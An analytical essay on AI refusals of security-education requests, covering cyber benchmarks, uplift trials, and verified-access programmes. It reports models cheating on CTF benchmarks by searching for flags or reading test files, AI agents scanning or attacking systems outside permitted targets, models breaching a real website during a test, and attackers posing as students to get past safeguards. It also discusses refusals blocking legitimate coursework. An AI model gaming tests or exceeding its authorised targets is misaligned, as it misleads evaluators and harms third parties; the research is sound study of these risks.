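Refusing to answer a malware student's question may waste only an evening of the student's time, but even that is too much if the answer would not have helped an attacker. Whether it would have helped depends on three questions that people often confuse: what a model can do alone, how much it adds to a person's ability, and whether it does so by answering requests that look like course work. A model might be able to break into networks unaided and still add little for a criminal who already has good tools. It might also help criminals a great deal, but only with tasks that no beginners' course assigns.

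### What models can do alone

In 2025, the usual evidence was CTF scores, which were high on easy puzzles and very low on hard ones. *Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Bakker and Hastings, 2025) describes connecting GPT-4o to Bandit, a CTF game for beginners. The model solved 18 of the 25 levels that suited the set-up, and two more after small hints. Anthropic reports that Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges at picoCTF that year and 19 of 20 in a contest between people and AI agents, but none in PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests. At an invitation-only event for technology companies, it solved 13 of 30 challenges within an hour and only two more over the next two days.

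Within about a year, AI models became able to solve most expert-level capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles. According to Digital Today, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 had solved an average of 71.4% of the institute's hardest CTF tasks, and Anthropic's restricted Mythos model 68.6%. AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take an expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

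A CTF puzzle is small and self-contained, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to complete a long chain of steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step range called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months on it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 78%. The median time was 15.4 hours, and the median computing cost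 was $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice the intruder, and the head start may have raised the success rate.

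Astra did less well in tests on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. Astra solved none of the challenges in the top "Elite" category. (It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are evidently a poor guide to what is difficult for a model.)

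### How cheating affects CTF scores

Benchmark scores can also be too high because models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark made from past CTF contests. The models had internet access, and players often publish solutions after a contest. The researchers counted it as cheating if a model searched online for the solution or the flag, or tried to read the flag from the test's own files. An AI judge and a pattern-matching script checked every transcript, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements.

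When the instructions didn't mention cheating, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved it. All but one of the 22 models cheated, and GPT-5.4 cheated on eight of the ten puzzles it passed. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% excluding passes that involved cheating.

The models might have been able to solve more than 26.1% honestly, because a model that looks up an answer might also have been able to work it out. When the researchers added a short instruction not to cheat, the honest solve rate rose to 36.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 honest solutions to 20. The models' ability on these puzzles was therefore probably closer to 36% than to either original figure. Each model tried each puzzle only once per instruction, and the researchers estimate that chance can move a model's result by about four puzzles, so small differences between models mean little.

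The audit casts much more doubt on scores from old puzzles than on the other evidence. Claude's 2025 contests used new challenges, and nobody had published a solution to AISI's newly built network. OpenAI had a related problem with Astra, which scored 100% on a possibly contaminated benchmark of known vulnerabilities. OpenAI therefore built a version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

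### Trials of people with and without AI

Measuring how much a model helps a person takes a trial in which similar people attempt the same task, some with AI and some without. A high score for a model working alone doesn't measure this. Few such trials exist for security work, and the main ones used models much less capable than Fable 5 or Astra.

The largest study was a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026. It gave half of its 157 participants access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had to complete three chains of attack on practice systems, covering networks, operating systems, and finding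 and exploiting flaws.

AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge were also 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this difference wasn't significant either.

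These results don't rule out a useful amount of help. If each group in the trial had 40 novices and about half of them finished, the difference between groups would have to reach about 22 percentage points to be statistically significant. A real advantage of 18 points could easily go undetected.

The models' safeguards may also have kept the measured uplift down. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. All of them had permission to attack the practice targets, so the refusals got in the way of legitimate work, as they would for a student. The trial therefore did not measure how much the same models could have added without safeguards.

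In spring 2026, RAND repeated the challenges with Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in place of the human participants. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved every challenge, taking under an hour on each and costing less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no real security knowledge. The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same.

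That is plausible, but no novice tried it. The researchers had to deal with stuck processes themselves, and at least one model saved time by building on what another had already done to the target. In the first study, people had to carry out a chatbot's advice, whereas Claude Code runs the commands itself. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from access to tools.

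*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent trial, let people use such an agent. It sorted 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing. One person in each pair, chosen at random, got Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network, and each verified finding earned 1 to 8 points, depending on its severity. The researchers also ran the same agent against the network once without a person.

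| | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found a weakness on an internal machine | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes, 73 times |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is strong evidence that AI helped, even in a small trial. Most of the extra points came from serious findings. But the highest individual score went to someone working without AI.

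The last column shows why a model's own performance is a poor substitute for measuring uplift. The agent alone scored higher than the average person with AI, but it never got past the externally facing machines, while most of the people using it did. Testing only the agent would have underestimated how far a person could get with it, although this comparison rests on a single agent run.

Contest results also suggest uplift, but the teams were not randomly assigned. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams of AI agents under human oversight competed with 958 human-only teams in NeuroGrid, a three-day contest on the training platform Hack The Box. The AI teams' overall solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams, according to the platform's analysis. TechIntelPro's *Hack The Box AI boosts cybersecurity productivity* reports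 that the AI teams' lead over the top human-only teams was only 27% to 16%. Many of the other human teams were probably casual entrants, which would make the larger ratio misleading.

This evidence and the earlier finding by Basque and colleagues that AI roughly doubled novices' rate of progress on compiled programs show that AI can help people with security tasks. They don't establish how much Fable or Astra would help a novice criminal, with or without safeguards.

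### What the alternatives already offer

The trials compared AI with no AI, but uplift depends on what else an attacker could use, including other companies' models. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the share of people who found something on an internal machine rose from 15% to 65% with DeepSeek. If a stronger model raised it to 80%, its uplift would be 65 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 15 for someone who could already use DeepSeek.

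Anthropic used the same comparison to defend Fable 5 after the June bypass. It found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could identify the same software flaws and reproduce the exploit demonstration. Even with Fable blocked, an attacker could therefore have got the same help from rival models.

Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in reaching this conclusion, since its best model was off the market. The comparison also covers only one set of requests, so it can't show that Fable's other hacking abilities are equally common. And if every company measures its model against its competitors' models, each can argue that its own adds nothing, even when all of them together add a great deal. Stricter rules at all the companies might deny attackers help that no single company could keep from them by acting alone.

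Downloadable models limit what even joint rules could achieve, because nobody can withdraw them once people have copies. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI found that such models performed as well as the best closed models had four months earlier, although the gap on The Last Ones was about seven months. One test run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

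If that pattern continues, blocking a new ability delays attackers by some months, which may still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to fix their systems. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps in ability. Blocking help with beginner's exercises no longer delays attackers, because downloadable models can already do far more than those exercises require.

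### Attackers who posed as students or testers

Some attackers explain their requests the way an honest student would. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes attackers who posed as CTF students or security researchers to get help from Gemini, Google's model. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that one China-linked attacker posing as a CTF player got advice on exploitation, phishing and hidden programs for controlling web servers. An Iranian group posed as university students. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had passed off an espionage campaign as defensive testing by a security firm.

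These reports show that attackers have used an educational pretext and that it has sometimes worked. They don't show how common this is, or how many honest students say the same thing. Both numbers affect how likely such a claim is to be false. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 users are malicious, that 20% of the malicious users claim to be playing a CTF, and that 1% of the other users truthfully say the same. There would be 20 false claims and 999 true ones. Someone who mentions a CTF would be about 20 times as likely as the average user to be an attacker, but 98% of the people who mention one would be honest.

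Even if a developer treated the claim as a slight warning sign, refusing everyone who makes it would mostly hit students.

The China-linked attacker also used the CTF pretext to ask for help with tasks that CTF puzzles seldom involve, especially phishing. A developer can make its model refuse to write phishing messages for anyone without affecting ordinary course work. Requests for help with exploitation are much harder to separate from that work.

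AI models can't always tell a real target from an exercise, even when nobody is lying to them. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking part in a CTF test run by Irregular broke into a real website, according to CyberScoop. A configuration error had given them internet access, and they treated the site as part of the test.

### Strict rules and beginner exercises

The best argument for strict rules is that a developer can't answer students without also answering attackers who send the same words. Some attackers are capable. Google has reported finding one with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and it believes the attacker used AI to develop the exploit. Helping an attacker by mistake does more harm when the model is an agent, because it can now carry out much of the attack instead of only giving advice.

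This supports blocking work that other tools can't do, such as finding new flaws in well-protected software or taking over a network like Zero Energy. It gives much less support to blocking an exercise whose answer is already public, because refusing to explain a puzzle's solution protects nobody if a model or a student can look it up. In the cheating audit, models with no instruction about cheating tried to cheat on 167 tasks, and 161 of these involved web searches.

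But that reason doesn't make every basic exercise harmless. Many teach students to exploit known flaws, which remain dangerous on systems that haven't been patched. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already use AI to exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, help with finding a well-known flaw added nothing, but an attacker who already knows about a flaw may still need help to exploit it.

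The RAND trial provides a possible argument against making basic help freely available. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack chain, and Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them basic skills, motivation or both. They call this "onboarding" and recommend that AI companies avoid enabling new would-be attackers. A beginners' course provides much the same help. If many potential criminals give up at the start, an introductory explanation could help them more than its technical content suggests.

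The evidence for this is weak, since the overall gains weren't significant and almost none of the participants finished the harder chains. Beginners can get the same start from textbooks and free practice sites, which AI companies' rules don't affect. A stronger test, which none of the trials above ran, would give one group of novices a model that explains basic exercises and another a model that refuses to, and let both use the web. If the first group got no further than the second against an unfamiliar target, there would be little security reason to refuse beginners.

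Honest users can also cause harm, which both sides of the argument usually overlook. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people with AI attacked or scanned something outside the permitted targets, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. They made 505 such attempts, though four people accounted for 87% of them. A student using an AI agent in a contest could likewise attack or scan another team's computer or a stranger's website. Refusing to explain a textbook flaw wouldn't prevent that. Organisers can prevent much of it by restricting the agent's network access to the permitted targets, whichever model the student uses.

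## What students gain from AI help and lose without it

If refusing beginners' questions does little to hinder attackers, it matters how much the answers help students. Researchers have studied several security contests in which players used AI, but they mostly measured how many puzzles players solved rather than what they learned.

Xi and colleagues analysed the 2025 language-model contests held by CSAW, a student-run security event, for teams in North America, the Middle East and North Africa, and India. Tang, Janis and colleagues gave an AI assistant to players in a 24-hour university contest at William & Mary and recorded their conversations with it (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, 2026). Kearns, Jones and colleagues examined six years of picoCTF records (*Skill or Shortcut?*, 2026). Syracuse University's *When AI Enters the Arena* describes a smaller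 event where 20 students worked alone on ten challenges and could use ChatGPT and Claude.

| Contest | People | What the organisers or researchers measured | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAW | 299 entrants in 95 teams | Challenges solved, style of conversation | None reported |
| William & Mary | 41 of 95 players | Contest scores, opinions, behaviour | 19 recorded |
| picoCTF | 14,286 players in 2026, plus earlier years | Scores and solving times | Not discussed |
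| Syracuse | 20 students | Challenges solved, speed | Not mentioned |

None of these results measures learning, which would require testing students without AI before and after they work with it. Xi and colleagues plan to add such tests, and the Syracuse organisers are still investigating whether AI helped their students learn.

### Higher scores at picoCTF

The picoCTF records cover by far the most people, many of them young. Kearns and colleagues, who work at the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs the platform, count more than a million registered users, over 14,000 classrooms, 16,000 teachers and 10.7 million solved challenges. Of the 14,286 people who entered the 2026 contest, 4,338 were in middle or high school. (They formed 2,978 teams, far fewer than the 10,460 that Anthropic gave for 2025, so the two presumably counted teams differently.)

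Scores rose abruptly in 2026. On average, more than 18% of competitors solved each hard challenge, up from 5–7% in earlier years. The first correct answer to a typical hard challenge came five minutes after the contest opened, compared with 40 to 340 minutes in previous years. Half of the American school teams solved at least one hard challenge, up from about one in five the year before. The top 50 teams solved every challenge and tied on points.

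Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most likely cause. They also considered easier puzzles, leaked answers and stronger entrants, but none fits well. Leaks, for instance, usually produce a late burst of solutions among weaker teams, but in 2026 the fast solutions came immediately and on new puzzles. The argument is persuasive, though the platform can't show which players used AI or what they asked it. The contest also took place before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so its results don't reflect the stricter safeguards introduced since then. If AI did cause the jump, players could still get plenty of help under the safeguards of early 2026.

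The white paper's main evidence on skill comes from people who competed in more than one year. Among 800 players who returned before AI tools were common, 84% improved their percentile rank. Among 3,824 who returned after 2023, only 41% did. Kearns and colleagues suggest that some of the later group may have relied on AI without building the underlying skill.

The comparison is weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. A percentile depends on how everyone else performs, so a returning player could learn as much as ever and still drop if newcomers have better tools. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a stronger field can't explain the whole gap, but they don't calculate how much it explains. The 84% also comes from only two years, 2021 and 2022, and the 2022 contest had an unusually large beginners' track.

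A less ambiguous sign comes from players who wrote to the organisers after their AI agents found fake flags on outside websites and submitted them without the players checking. Some wanted their disqualification reversed, and some asked the organisers to get the fake flags taken down. There were only a few such cases, but these players clearly hadn't followed what their agents were doing.

### Asking for answers and asking for understanding

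The recorded conversations give a better idea of how students use AI. In CSAW's standard contest, 75 teams enrolled, 38 took part and 22 submitted valid work on 16 challenges. The 17 teams that used ordinary chat solved an average of 2.7 challenges, the two that built autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and the three that combined chat with agents averaged 7.7. The groups are small, and teams able to build an agent probably already had more experience, as Xi and colleagues point out.

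They also had GPT-5.2 label 48 chat conversations by how much of the thinking the student did. Two people checked 15 of the labels and agreed with 12. In 29 conversations, the model led the work and the student mostly asked for the answer or the next step. These averaged fewer than two rounds. Only seven were real collaborations, in which students broke the problem down and tested ideas, and those averaged about ten rounds.

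Tang and colleagues found much the same in 2,299 messages from 38 players. Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, players typically returned its output 23 seconds later, and they almost never rejected a command. The weakest teams often resubmitted the same challenge, hoping for a better answer. Tang and colleagues call this "answer shopping" and report that it succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' tasks overall, although their appendix seems to define the 13% as a failure rate.

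One player, User 21, used the assistant very differently, repeatedly asking for information and applying each answer to the next task. User 21 solved several challenges and finished second among the 12 participants who started with no knowledge of the contest's subjects. The hardest part, User 21 said, was not knowing what to ask. This is the best individual case of AI as a teacher in any of the four contests, but it is one person, and the evidence is still a contest score.

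Scores have also become a poor measure of understanding. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models available to players, earned enough points without human help to finish second in the contest, for about $95. A student who lets the model do everything can therefore outscore one who learns a lot but solves only three puzzles.

### The refusals that players met

Of the four contests, only the one at William & Mary produced a count of refusals. A researcher read the conversations and found 19 cases in which the assistant's safeguards stopped it from helping. If about half of the 2,299 messages were replies, that is roughly 1.7% of replies, well below the 12.2% in the student defence competition. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the William & Mary contest used newer models and a person counted the refusals.

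The same researcher recorded other failures far more often, with 214 errors of logic and 182 fabrications. Even so, several players named the safeguards as the most frustrating part of using the assistant.

People with little experience of AI made up 22 of the 41 participants, but 91% of the refusals were in their conversations. No whole number out of 19 comes to 91%, so Tang and colleagues presumably weighted the count. In one case, a player asked for the social security number of a challenge's target. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the frustration to user error, and note that agents running on the same models didn't have the same trouble.

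User error probably causes these refusals, but they are still an obstacle for students. Beginners don't yet know which details a model needs to recognise an exercise, so safeguards that depend on those details will hinder them most.

The CSAW study could easily have missed refusals. A team had to solve at least one challenge to count as a valid submission, and 16 of the 38 teams that took part didn't manage this. If refusals had stopped a team completely, it would be missing from the analysis. (Many of the beginners' agents had "safety guardrails", but these were rules the students wrote themselves, for instance to stop an agent from reading the flag directly.)

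CSAW also ran a five-week contest for beginners, in which 29 students built simple agents to solve five challenges that each involved exploiting compiled programs. The organisers chose challenges that ChatGPT had proved able to solve, and all 18 teams submitted work. A teacher who set the same exercises using Claude Fable today would run into its block on developing exploits.

### Explanations and finished solutions

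Outside security, researchers have tested learning directly. Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on a collection of 1,686 papers for AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review, and found only 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Although K-12 refers to primary and secondary school, most of the studies of students took place in higher education. Of the subjects studied, programming is the closest to security.

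Walker and colleagues distinguish AI that explains material or guides a student's thinking from AI that produces the work. Students generally learned more when AI explained than when it did the work, though neither use helped consistently. Schwartz (2026) notes in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an Education Week article on the research, that nearly all uses came with caveats, even the more promising ones.

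Several of the studies resemble what happens in a security class:

- Canadian undergraduates who were new to programming had AI write complete solutions. They did well on the task but showed little understanding of the solution or the ideas behind it.
- American college students used ordinary chatbots to study unfamiliar material, and did better on later tests without AI.
- On an American mathematics platform, students could easily paste some practice problems into a chatbot, while problems with graphs were harder to enter. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the easily pasted problems than on the graph problems. In supervised tests, they also did worse on that type by comparison.

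The mathematics study is the closest thing to evidence on refused solutions. The students weren't refused help, but graphs that couldn't be pasted made finished answers harder to get, and students seem to have learned more where this happened. However, the study wasn't a randomised trial, and being unable to paste a graph is a milder obstacle than having a model end the conversation.

Deming (2026) reads the field more favourably in *The education of an AI skeptic*. The economist reviewed 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. The share of positive results was almost the same among the 14 studies whose researchers had verifiably registered their plans in advance, so unpublished failures probably don't explain the favourable count. Deming's count includes studies of feedback and writing, and the two reviews used different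 standards for what to include. Both reviews still support the same main point, that students lose when AI thinks for them. Deming adds that AI can be an excellent tutor for students who do their own thinking first.

Refusing to explain a problem therefore probably harms a student's learning more than refusing to solve it. An explanation of why a program crashes on long input is the kind of help most likely to teach the student something. A student who is refused a finished exploit loses some points, but may learn more by having to write it.

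This benefit isn't guaranteed. A beginner who gets neither the solution nor a hint may give up, and one who gets the solution from another model gains nothing from the first model's refusal. Students can also learn from a finished solution. Kearns and colleagues describe a student who takes the AI's answer apart, tests where it fails and builds an understanding of the system from there. The conversations from both contests suggest that few players do this under time pressure.

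AI companies draw their lines according to danger, which sorts requests quite differently:

| | Explanation | Finished solution |
|---|---|---|
| Probably allowed on Claude Fable | How a type of flaw arises | The full answer to a forensics puzzle |
| Probably blocked on Claude Fable | Why the student's own exploit fails | A working exploit |

Refusing to give a student a working exploit may help them learn, but refusing to help with their own failed exploit probably does harm, because they have already done the thinking that Deming recommends. A student who asks a model to do all their forensics homework will rarely be refused, since Anthropic's safeguards aren't meant to protect learning.

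### What a refusal might cost

There appears to be no published study that measures how much learning students lose through refusals. The likely losses are easy to list, but the data on them are thin:

| Possible loss | Data |
|---|---|
| Time | Some: counts of follow-up requests, and complaints, but no minutes |
| Abandoned topics | None |
| A move to downloadable models or other tools | None on students who moved because of a refusal |
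| Unequal access | A little: who met refusals in one contest |

The best evidence on delays comes from the RAND trial, in which many of the participants who got refusals had to follow up repeatedly. The William & Mary players also listed safeguards among the things that slowed them down. Neither study measured how long the delays lasted. Rephrasing a question might take a student a minute, while learning the subject from a textbook might take an evening, though the student might learn it better that way.

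The most serious loss could be students giving up on a topic. It could also be the hardest to detect, because a student who stops studying exploitation after a few refusals doesn't complain or get a low score. Novices in the RAND trial gained most from AI at the start, so an early refusal would probably do more harm than a later one. Half of the teams that enrolled in CSAW's standard contest never took part. Xi and colleagues attribute the small number of valid submissions to difficulty and uneven preparation, and nobody seems to have asked whether refusals contributed.

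Students who are refused can also switch to another AI product. The CSAW teams that worked by chat mentioned about 1.5 AI products each on average, so moving between them is normal. The published list contains no downloadable model, although that was in 2025, when such models were weaker. A student loses little by switching to a model that is as good, but a worse one gives more wrong answers, which are hard for a beginner to notice.

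Because students can easily switch models, refusing to give them a solution is also less likely to make them do the work. Deming describes a course at Brown University that supposedly banned AI. Students averaged 96% on an exam they took at home and 49% on a supervised one, and many dropped the course rather than sit the second exam. Deming thinks such unenforceable bans are unfair to students because they make it hard to do the right thing. One company's refusal has a similar effect, because students who accept it do the exercise themselves, while others get the answer from a rival model and finish ahead of them on the scoreboard.

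Refusals may also widen existing gaps between students. The William & Mary figures suggest that people who know least about AI meet the most refusals, but they cover only 19 cases from one contest. Students learning alone can't turn to a good teacher or an experienced clubmate when an AI refuses, and age limits may keep school pupils from applying for looser safeguards. Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI in general narrows or widens inequality, so research on other subjects offers little guidance.

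### A trial that could measure the loss

A randomised trial could settle much of this. Suppose that many classes take the same introductory unit on exploiting practice programs. Researchers assign each class at random to one of three versions of the same AI model:

- Full help: the model explains and also writes finished solutions.
- Explanations only: the model explains ideas and the student's own mistakes, but won't write the exploit or give the flag.
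- Refusal: the model declines both kinds of request when they concern exploitation.

Comparing full help with explanations only would show how refusing solutions affects learning, and comparing explanations only with complete refusal would show the effect of refusing explanations too. Assigning whole classes to one version makes students less likely to pass answers between versions. The researchers would need a model that doesn't add refusals of its own, either a downloadable one or one with relaxed safeguards.

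Tang and colleagues suggest an assistant that asks for a student's reasoning before it gives a hint, starts with concepts and gives less help as the student improves. That sounds promising, but it would be better to add it as a fourth group than to replace the plain explanations-only version. With a replacement, nobody could tell whether students had benefited from the better tutoring or from being refused solutions.

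All students would take a test before the unit and a supervised one afterwards, with unfamiliar programs and no AI. A third test some months later would be worthwhile, because in the studies with lasting gains that Walker and colleagues describe, the longest follow-ups were only about a week after the lesson. Researchers would also record time spent, unfinished exercises and any other AI tools students used.

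The analysis has to count every student in the group they were originally assigned to, even those who dropped out or switched to another model. Otherwise the refusal group could look good merely because its discouraged students had left. Counting students this way would measure the effect of one assistant's refusals when others are available, which is the situation a company's policy creates.

The trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

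$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

students. For a modest difference of 0.3 standard deviations, that is about 175. Classmates tend to score alike, however, so assigning whole classes calls for more. The number has to be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the class size and ρ measures how alike classmates are. With classes of 25 and a ρ of 0.15, the multiplier is 4.6, which gives about 800 students, or 32 classes, in each group. Three groups would need 96 classes, fewer than 1% of those registered with picoCTF. Adjusting for the first test would reduce the number.

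Some students would get less help than others, so the exercises shouldn't count towards grades, and everyone should get full help once the trial is over. AI companies could also run a cheaper version of the trial. If more classes asked for relaxed safeguards than a company could check at once, it could draw lots to decide which went first, then give the same test to classes with access and classes still waiting.

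## Verified access for students and teachers

A lottery like that would need a way for classes to apply for relaxed safeguards. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak both offer verified access, which means the company relaxes its safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Both companies designed their programmes for working defenders. Neither mentions students, courses or capture-the-flag contests in its current rules, although Anthropic lists universities among the organisations that can apply. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says in passing that approved users can continue to support "security education", but sets no terms for classes.

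### What the programmes require

Anthropic's tiers for defensive work, authorised attacks and critical systems also differ in who can apply:

| Tier | Who can apply | Plans | People covered | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Any paid plan, or the API | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Enterprise or API | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
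| Specialized | Organisations | Enterprise or API | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals must show Anthropic a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic retains data from everyone in the programme, except some organisations that already have an exemption, to look for misuse. The relaxed safeguards apply to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not to Fable. A student who has been using Fable 5.2 would therefore switch to Mythos 5.2. The underlying model is the same, but Pro subscribers can use Mythos 5.2 only by buying extra credits.

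Daybreak has two levels that need approval, Blue and Red, and individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires applicants to be at least 18, pass an identity check, have an eligible paid plan and turn on a stricter login setting. They also need a physical security key, a small device that confirms who is logging in. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. The programme isn't available in every region.

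Under Blue alone, OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models. The company says it is working to reduce refusals by GPT-6 Astra under Blue, and points Blue users to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the meantime.

Here is how four applicants would probably fare under these rules:

| Applicant | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A 16-year-old CTF player | Probably no access | No access |
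| A university student | Defense Access at most | Blue at most |
| A lecturer applying for a department | Defense Access is realistic, Red Team Access unlikely | Blue is possible, Red uncertain |
| A company that runs a practice platform | Its staff may qualify, but it can't offer learners a chat tutor with relaxed safeguards | The same, with a separate partner programme for limited products |

### The school player and the university student

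The 16-year-old's Daybreak application fails on age alone. Anthropic gives no minimum age in the rules for its own programme, but in 2025 its general terms limited Claude accounts to adults. If that is still the case, the player can't open the account needed to apply. Age limits matter in this field because many learners are young. Nearly a third of picoCTF's 2026 entrants were in middle or high school. OpenAI doesn't explain its age limit in the Daybreak rules. The limit may have more to do with the legal difficulty of handling minors' identity documents than with any special risk from young hackers.

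A 20-year-old student has a reasonable chance of getting access from Anthropic, which lists individual researchers and bug bounty hunters among the people Defense Access is for. Coursework isn't on the list, so much would depend on how a reviewer reads the student's description of the work. Agarwal (2026) reported in *Teen hacker, who exposed CBSE's OSM flaws, gets Anthropic's cyber programme access* that Anthropic had accepted a 19-year-old in India. The applicant had already found flaws in a system used by the country's Central Board of Secondary Education, which is much stronger evidence than most students could offer.

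The rules for individuals have also tightened since then. In June, Anthropic's programme had a single level of access, and Agarwal lists exploiting vulnerabilities among the work it allowed on Opus models. Exploit development now requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. Anthropic let existing members keep their old terms on the models they were already using, so the 19-year-old may have more freedom on an older model than a new applicant would have on a current one.

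Defense Access would suit a student on a malware course, but it excludes the exploit writing that many contests require. Blue might help somewhat more with simple exploits on GPT-6 Sol. Blue is unlikely to be enough for hard puzzles, because even with it the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2% of OpenAI's advanced test requests.

The student also has to consider who owns the target. By default, Anthropic approves security work on an applicant's own code, products and infrastructure, along with independent bug bounty research that follows the bounty's rules. A contest server belongs to somebody else, who has invited the players to attack it. That is very similar to a bug bounty, but Anthropic hasn't said whether contests count. OpenAI's condition fits contests better because it lets users test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, which contest organisers give.

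### The lecturer

An owner or administrator of the university's Claude account has to apply. A lecturer can't get approved as an individual and share the account with a class. Each Claude organisation (Anthropic's term for a group account) needs its own application, so a department with its own organisation could apply without involving the rest of the university.

This could work well for a malware analysis course. Defense Access has no default limit on users, and administrators on Enterprise plans or the API can restrict it to the class. The university must confirm that it uses multi-factor login and replaces its API keys (the passwords that software uses) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant login methods and stop accepting long-lived keys. These requirements are reasonable for a company's security team, but more of a burden for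 a lecturer with 200 first-year students.

A course on exploitation would need Red Team Access. Anthropic describes the proof it wants from several kinds of applicant, all of them professional testing firms or the red teams of companies and governments. A teaching department is closest to an in-house red team, which has to provide:

- Proof of a security programme, such as a certificate under the ISO/IEC 27001 security standard or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months.
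- The testing team's name, its leader and its approximate size.
- Confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.
- Evidence of skill, which can be an offensive security certification, public research or a redacted test report.

A university with a strong security group might be able to supply all of this, but would still have difficulty getting access for its students. Only members of the team named in the application can have access, the organisation must run background checks, and the work must be done on devices it controls. The limit of 75 people includes administrators. If an organisation on the API exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number comes down, so adding one late student could cut off the whole class.

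Even a well-documented application from a university might fail, because a university's main business is teaching and research. Anthropic said in an earlier October version of the rules that the programme is "built for defense" and that organisations whose main business lies elsewhere may not qualify. Anthropic does invite universities to apply, so this probably isn't a bar, but a lecturer can't tell in advance how much it will matter.

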